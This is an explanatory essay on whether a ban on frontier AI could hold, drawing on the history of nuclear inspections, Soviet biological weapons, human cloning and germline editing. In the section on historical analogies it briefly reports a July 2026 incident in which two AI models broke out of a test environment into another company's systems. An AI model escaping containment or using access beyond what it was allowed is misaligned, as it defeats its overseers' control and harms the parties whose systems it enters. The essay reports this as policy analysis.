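# Historical precedents for and against the feasibility of banning frontier AI

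## The dispute over banning frontier AI and what past bans can show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training that produces them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models in large data centres. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, some politicians have asked governments to ban part or all of this work. Most of them fear superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

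One objection to banning frontier AI is that a ban would not work, because developers would carry on in secret or the work would move to countries that ignore the ban, and the same technology would arrive anyway in worse hands. Both sides of this dispute appeal to history, since governments and scientists have tried to forbid or control nuclear weapons, biological weapons, human cloning, heritable gene editing in humans and narcotic drugs. The fairly narrow question for those cases is whether somebody would break a ban on frontier AI in secret, who it would be, and whether anyone would find out in time.

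### What the proposals ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. They do not name anyone to enforce it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But a moratorium is a halt that lasts until some date or condition, and the signatories name two conditions.

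The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, filled that gap a month later with a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would sign first and persuade other states to join. Signatories would neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Inspectors would enforce limits on training, mainly by tracking the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

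Most of the calls from 2026 are for less than a ban. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, he proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). None of these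 proposals is binding so far.

The furthest-reaching bill in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate or circumvent either. Their definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one because it includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not advanced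 since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Who predicts secret development, and who predicts lost leadership

People often conflate two warnings about banning AI. One is that a ban would drive the work underground. The other is that a country with a ban would fall behind countries without one, where the work could continue openly.

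Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave both warnings in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, when GPT-4 was the frontier and the proposal under discussion was a pause. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the essay's main predictions. Belrose expected that illegal labs would spring up in the countries that paused and would rent training hardware abroad to escape detection. The least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign labs, many of them remotely, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to leap ahead. Belrose also thought that a state might sign an agreement and covertly continue its research. Belrose did not derive these forecasts from the record of any earlier ban.

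*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece in the minor outlet Mindplex, gives the plainest version of the claim that a ban would drive AI development underground. Responding to the October 2025 statement, it predicts that black-market systems and underground labs would appear and that only outlaws would end up developing superintelligence.

Better-known opponents of a ban have mostly warned about falling behind other countries rather than about secret projects. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, summarised an article against a ban by its own Daniel Castro, including his argument that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind. The trade site Inside Telecom, in *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, reported that Castro also said a ban would drive research underground, but ITIF's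 summary does not mention this. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026) replied that China "will not stop" because the United States does, and would gain a decisive lead. Amodei, who wants to slow down, has a similar worry about leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

If China would openly decline to join a ban, past cases of hidden weapons laboratories are not relevant precedents, and better inspections would not help.

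Some supporters of a ban accept the argument about lost leadership and use it to oppose bans limited to one country. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls a purely domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament", since companies could build superintelligence elsewhere. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, instead proposes that the United Kingdom first prohibit superintelligence domestically and then assemble a coalition of states.

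Under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it, and that a sceptical leader would hesitate to defy them. A leader who expects the builder of superintelligence to die with everyone else gains nothing by cheating, but one who expects the builder to dominate the world has a strong incentive to cheat, which grows as others comply more faithfully. The argument therefore works only if the belief that superintelligence would kill its builder becomes common among people who control large amounts of compute.

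### Three ways to fail and three kinds of ban

Covert non-compliance means secretly doing what one has agreed, or is legally required, not to do. Open refusal means staying out of an agreement, or leaving it, and developing the technology without hiding it. Displacement means that a banned activity moves to places or people the ban does not reach. To counter covert non-compliance, governments need verification, which consists of the inspections, monitoring and intelligence that parties use to check on one another. To counter open refusal, they need inducements or threats, because everybody already knows what the refusing state is doing. To counter displacement, they need a ban that covers more territory or more people. These problems can also occur together. For example, Belrose's illegal lab, which hides at home and rents its hardware abroad, combines covert non-compliance with displacement.

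Bans also differ in whom they bind. A treaty binds states, and a state that wants to cheat can use its secrecy laws, budget and police to protect the project. Criminal law binds private individuals, who have to hide from a government with powers of search and arrest. A moratorium within a profession binds people mainly through reputation, funding and access to journals, so it works best where a small community agrees about the danger. The Future of Life Institute tried a moratorium of this kind on AI in 2023, with an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. AI companies went on as before, and Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that many of the people who wrote or signed the letter ignored it.

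The five historical cases fall into this scheme roughly as follows.

| Case | Kind of ban | Main way it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Treaty between states | Open refusal by a few states; covert programmes in some others |
| Baruch Plan of 1946, for international control of atomic energy | Proposed treaty, never in force | Open refusal by the Soviet Union |
| Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 | Treaty between states | Covert non-compliance by the Soviet Union |
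| Human cloning and germline editing (changes to DNA that descendants inherit) | Professional moratorium alongside national laws | Covert non-compliance by a scientist in China |
| Drug prohibition | Criminal law, with treaties behind it | Covert non-compliance by private persons; displacement |

A ban on frontier AI would not fit neatly into any one row. MIRI's draft is a treaty, but it would oblige each signatory to police its own companies and researchers. Sanders and Casar propose criminal law, with a commitment to seek agreements abroad. Under either approach, a government could hide a programme from other governments, and private groups could hide from a government that intends to comply. Evidence about one of these problems is of limited use for judging the other.

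### Why the record is hard to read

Counting successes and failures will not settle the matter, because the record leaves out cases on both sides. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues that people undercount restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas lists technologies that states or inventors considered and then delayed or dropped: radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, an early Soviet internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. People remember new weapons and broken arms treaties more readily than machines that nobody built, which get little mention in the record, if any. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so mistake a decision to hold back for a technical limit.

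This is a good argument against calling any technology inevitable, but a weaker one for thinking that bans hold. Maas grants that cost, political instability and infighting ended some of these projects, and few of them involved a prohibition that somebody was trying to break. One odd exception is the mechanised sawmill, which the English left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. The supposed ban worked without enforcement, though presumably nobody had much to gain by testing it.

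Maas also doubts that AI resembles the favourable cases. Restraint came more easily where development was long and uncertain with no profitable product along the way, where a single institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked it. AI already earns large revenues and has many developers. Public dislike is more evident now than in 2022. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, so some caution about the figure is warranted.

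Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because historians know of a secret violation only if somebody exposed it. If the parties to a treaty commit V secret violations, and each has a probability d of coming to light, the record will contain about d × V of them. An empty record is equally consistent with a treaty that everyone kept (V = 0) and a treaty with many violations and almost no chance of detection. Counting known violations therefore makes bans look more effective than they were, and for a given amount of cheating, the bias is largest for the bans with the worst verification.

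The possibility of hidden violations does not help opponents of a ban much either, since it is not evidence that any occurred. Some violations would also be hard to conceal for long. Instruments detect nuclear explosions from far away, and a secret AI project that gave its owners great power would presumably be discovered eventually, though perhaps too late to matter. The two biases do not cancel out, because Maas's concerns how often people leave a technology alone, while the bias from secrecy concerns how often people who promised to do so kept their word. Nobody knows how large either bias is.

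People draw opposite conclusions even from undisputed facts. *Pause For Thought* recounts the 2023 debate, in which Gerald Monroe argued that the history of nuclear weapons proved a pause was impossible, because many countries built the bomb. David Manheim argued that it proved a pause could work, because fewer countries built the bomb than would have without international cooperation. Monroe was comparing the outcome with perfect success, while Manheim was comparing it with having no treaty. Manheim later conceded that the nuclear analogy had led him to underestimate how hard a full moratorium would be, but he still did not think one was impossible.

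The choice of analogy can decide the conclusion before anyone looks at the facts of a case. Vermeer's study for RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption software and genetic engineering, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them. Nuclear technology has both peaceful and dangerous uses, but it is very hard to develop and depends on physical materials that authorities can control. Encryption also has both kinds of use, but it has low barriers to entry and consists mostly of knowledge and code. When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, determined users obtained it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors.

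For Vermeer, the best precedent depends on how AI turns out. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that authorities can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering may be the better guide, and encryption is a warning against heavy-handed controls. If it poses little danger, the Internet is an adequate model. A supporter of a ban who reasons from nuclear weapons therefore assumes that frontier AI will keep needing scarce and visible equipment, while an opponent who reasons from encryption assumes that it soon will not.

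Secrecy can also bias the study. Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that is broadly considered adverse and follows from a breach of existing controls. If nobody discovers a breach, people cannot judge its outcome, so the study cannot count it as a failure.

Vermeer draws a firmer conclusion from the genetic engineering case, that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks, although an alarming incident could change that. Such an incident may have occurred in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* soon afterwards still stopped short of asking for a halt.

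MIRI's drafters favor the nuclear analogy because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. But the drafters also expect better algorithms and hardware to make frontier AI easier to build over time, so their treaty would restrict research into more efficient training as well as the training itself.

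## The case that bans can hold: nuclear weapons, human cloning and germline editing

Supporters of a ban cite nuclear weapons more often than any other precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the nuclear non-proliferation regime as one model for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop large training runs. MIRI based the opening article of its draft treaty on that of the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Aaron Scher, one of MIRI's drafters, said in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that past arms control shows a treaty on AI would not be totally unprecedented, but that this does not make it easy.

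### The nuclear bargain

The NPT has two classes of members. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

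In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, which is not quite a forecast. American alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb under American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. Even so, dozens of countries that could have built nuclear weapons by now have not.

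Open refusal has weakened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than secret cheating has. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea is the only state that joined, cheated and went on to build a bomb.

### What inspectors found and what they missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks compliance through safeguards, which work much like an audit. Each state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and regularly calculate:

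material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A discrepancy in the accounts too large to be measurement error suggests that somebody has diverted material or kept poor records. But the accounts cover only what the state declared, so a state that secretly builds a separate plant can pass every audit.

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) dates the undetected programme from 1980 to 1991. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them sweeping powers to search. By then Iraq had made small amounts of enriched uranium, none of it suitable for a bomb, and was probably a few years from having a weapon.

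The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs to test for traces of nuclear material. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, described the change as a move from accounting to "detective work". The protocol is voluntary, and Iran has never ratified it.

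Inspectors had more success in North Korea. The country joined the NPT in 1985, under Soviet pressure, but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could date each batch by measuring the proportions of the two in residue from the equipment. The samples indicated three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. North Korea refused access to two waste sites that could have settled the question, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

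Peh and Park argue that the regime therefore worked, because it is meant to expose violations and leave punishment to others. This is fair to the inspectors, who cannot punish anyone. The exposure gave other governments 13 years' warning before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

Inspectors did not make the initial discovery in the other cases. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. It had bought bomb designs and many centrifuge parts but had made no weapons material. In Syria, Israeli intelligence identified a nearly finished reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007. Peh and Park credit the IAEA with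 detecting the reactor through uranium particles in samples from 2008, but this gives the agency too much credit because Israel had already destroyed the building.

An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that it existed. The agency later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons design until 2003. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb, and nobody has shown that it built one.

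Inspectors' measurements exposed only one of these five programmes. The others came to light through a war, spies, a seized cargo and exiles. But all five were exposed before they produced a bomb, because a weapons programme takes years and needs large plants. This is the best evidence that supporters of an AI ban can draw from the nuclear record, but it depends on cheating being slow. South Africa, which was outside the treaty when it built its bombs, is a reason for caution. Foreign governments suspected a programme, but there was no public confirmation of the arsenal until President de Klerk announced in 1993 that it had existed.

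### Iran after the bombing

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to near weapons grade in plants that inspectors visited. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

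The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter.

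Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack but would resume safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not demand access until the agency condemned the attacks, and denied that secrecy was the reason (Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Members of Iran's parliament have registered bills to leave the NPT, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

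Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. The agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The attacks set back Iran's known plants but made any secret programme harder to detect.

MIRI, in an essay on countries outside its proposed treaty, calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. Both cases show that governments will punish such states severely. But North Korea has had the bomb for twenty years despite sanctions, and the result in Iran is still unknown.

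The treaty's members could not agree on a response either. Their review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint statement, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected that sentence and wanted the statement to condemn the attacks. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected.

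The failure of these conferences is weak evidence of cheating, though. The 2022 conference failed because of a disagreement over a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation, and the 2015 conference because of one over a proposed meeting on the Middle East. The treaty still binds its 191 parties, as a UN official stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

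### Whether one failure is too many

A regime against nuclear weapons can do a great deal of good even if a few states acquire them, because nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than 25. But if a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence would have to stop every attempt to build one.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A note to its first article credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with limiting the number of nuclear states, but lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as failures. It also compares the creation of even one superintelligence outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". The draft is therefore much stricter than the NPT.

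| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| States that stay out | Break no promise by building weapons | Cannot buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members |
| Suspected secret sites | The IAEA may ask for a special inspection, but rarely does | The host must give access within 24 hours if a majority of a 15-member council approves |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |
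| Violations | The IAEA can refer them to the Security Council, where five states have a veto | Members may act themselves, with military force as a last resort |

The standard is demanding because small risks add up across many states. If 190 states each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of secretly building a forbidden system, the chance that none did so would be 0.995^190, or about 39 per cent, so the ban would probably fail at least once. If only ten states had the means to try, the chance that none did so would be about 95 per cent. In reality, the chances differ between states and their decisions affect one another, but the example suggests why MIRI would rather keep chips away from most countries than rely on their promises.

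The stricter terms have their own weaknesses. A state can refuse a 24-hour inspection, as North Korea refused the IAEA. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, it is not obvious that attacking a suspect data centre would help inspectors learn more. Members would also hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed violator, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

The objection also depends on its premise. Someone who thinks people might survive the first superintelligence, or who mainly wants time for safety research, could count a ban that held for 15 years as a success even if it then broke down.

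### Human cloning

To clone a person, scientists would put the nucleus of one of that person's cells into an egg whose nucleus had been removed, then implant the resulting embryo in a womb. The child would be a genetic twin of that person, born years later. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, in this way, many countries outlawed the procedure for humans. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it, but its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over any attempt.

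In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), even Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long AI pause, counts human cloning and germline editing among the moratoria that became lasting bans, rather than those that governments or scientists soon lifted. Barnett gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. The evidence for any general pattern is limited. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria, from whaling to virus research, and found the existing literature "strikingly thin".

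Barnett thought that keeping AI paused for decades would probably take a global police state, because training would become cheap. A commenter replied that a strong taboo would be enough, and asked how many human clones had been born even though no police state was there to prevent it. Barnett answered that several well-funded companies were already trying to build human-level AI, and doubted that any such effort had ever existed for human cloning. He added that cloning one human might cost tens of millions of dollars, while a trained AI could be copied, so one rich person would need to succeed only once.

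As far as anyone can tell, no human clone has been born, as the commenter implies. Hank Greely, a law professor, reviews the claims to the contrary in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. The fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos reported implanting cloned embryos but no birth, and another, Severino Antinori, spoke of pregnancies. Clonaid, a project linked to a religious sect, said it had produced 13 living clones by 2004 but never let anyone test them. A secret clone could still go unnoticed, because it would look like any other child.

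The taboo is not the only reason human cloning has been held back, because cloning primates is also hard. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first macaques cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogates to obtain two healthy infants. Few doctors would risk that many failed pregnancies in women, even if the law allowed it.

Barnett's reply is also mostly right. Clonaid was barely a company, with little money or standing. Better-funded biotechnology firms have cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and others sell cloned pets and livestock, but no serious company is known to have tried to produce a cloned child. Barnett's argument leaves open why. Investors may have stayed away partly because of the laws and public disgust, in which case the lack of such companies is a sign that the ban worked. A ban on frontier AI could not prevent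 companies from forming in this way, because they already exist.

### Germline editing and He Jiankui

Germline editing makes heritable changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this far easier after 2012. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to do so. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start such pregnancies until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

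He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in the volunteers' place. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in 2018, and a third child in 2019.

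Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and he told at least one of them about the pregnancy, but none of them spoke out publicly. *MIT Technology Review* discovered the project in November 2018, after the twins' birth, when it found his entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He was already preparing to announce the births himself, and a scientist who wanted no credit might have stayed hidden for much longer.

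In March 2019 a group including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called in *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium on creating gene-edited children, but not on laboratory research. The US National Institutes of Health supported the call, but Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR, objected that a moratorium might last indefinitely and would suppress open discussion. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* replied that a pause would give people time for that discussion. Less openness could also make violations harder to detect, since researchers who expect punishment have more reason to hide their work.

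That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who had announced similar plans, did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called them premature. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since the three that resulted from He's work.

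The ban on heritable editing now faces the kind of pressure that Barnett thought cloning had escaped. In May 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on it. Within months, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly working towards embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is far less than the budgets of AI companies, but far more than anyone is known to have spent on cloning a child. Preventive says it will first study whether editing can be safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company had considered working in countries where the procedure is legal, such as the United Arab Emirates.

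## The case that bans breed secret violation: Soviet biological weapons and illegal drugs

Opponents of an AI ban can point to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which its most powerful members could not enforce. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, then spent nearly two decades running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments strongly suspected violations by 1980 but had no inside witness until 1989.

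### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons to deliver them. They may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether a laboratory breaks the treaty depends largely on what its owners intend. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defends this broad definition because it covers technologies that nobody foresaw in 1972. But it treats the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness.

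The BWC has no inspectors and no equivalent of the IAEA. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they expected Moscow to refuse them, and partly because they did not much fear a Soviet germ attack. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969.

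### Biopreparat

According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), the modern Soviet programme began with a secret decree in 1971. A well-connected biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had persuaded the leadership that new biotechnology could produce better weapons. In 1973, a year after signing the BWC, the government founded Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian enterprise. Many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products. The whole programme grew to 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. Much of this detail comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The CIA thought Alibek exaggerated the programme's output, but Western visitors later found plants with enormous capacity.

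The Soviet authorities kept even a conspiracy this large from leaking by telling most of the staff very little. New recruits believed that they were doing ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. Those with the next level of clearance heard that the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme, and only scientists with higher clearance learned that they were making weapons. The KGB spied on all of them, and many worked in closed cities that appeared on no map.

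The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October, American analysts re-examined their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

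By March 1980, members of a US intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that the department itself was the one agency to dissent. The department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

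The committee was right, but it could not convince outsiders. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to review the evidence, but he was sceptical and in 1988 called the Soviet account "completely plausible". Washington had hurt its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators never substantiated. Even the CIA's head of arms control, Doug MacEachin, thought the American estimates of the Soviet programme went beyond the evidence. Meselson changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. He and his colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

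Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow the following May. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the defence minister had already blocked a modest proposal to share information, and that in August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited several sites from January 1991. Soviet staff had hidden what they could and memorised cover stories, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive aerosols and far more containment than the supposed research needed.

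Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation early in 1992 and banned the programme that April. Alibek defected later that year and supplied most of the technical detail. An American expert at first dismissed some of it as "sheer fantasy".

For opponents of a ban, the worst part of this record may be that exposing the violations achieved so little. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The programme shrank when the Soviet state collapsed and ran out of money. Russia soon went back to blaming tainted meat for the outbreak. Smithson notes that it has never let outsiders into its main military biological sites, which it is now modernising.

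The treaty did not create the programme, though. Soviet work on biological weapons dates from 1928, and the 1971 decree came before the treaty opened for signature. The ban gave Soviet leaders a reason to hide what they were already planning. It also gave them an opportunity to gain an advantage, because they expected their rivals to comply.

### The prediction that China would cheat

In R Street's commentary *Stop the AI Pause*, three policy researchers used the Soviet case against the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. They gave it one sentence, as a warning against democracies halting alone. But the Biological Weapons Convention bound both sides, so the case is instead a warning about treaties, which many supporters of a ban offer as the alternative to halting alone.

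In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would sign an AI agreement and break it. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China trails in AI and would gain from slowing the leader.

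They never mention the BWC, which would have been their best evidence. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and "Soviet nuclear arms control", without naming a Soviet treaty, and refer readers to a US government report on compliance. Neither example fits their prediction well. As they say, other governments knew that Germany was rearming and lacked the will to stop it. The Soviet nuclear record is mixed. In 1983, American satellites detected a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and tore the radar down. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. After the inspections had ended, Russia tested a missile that the United States later said broke that treaty too.

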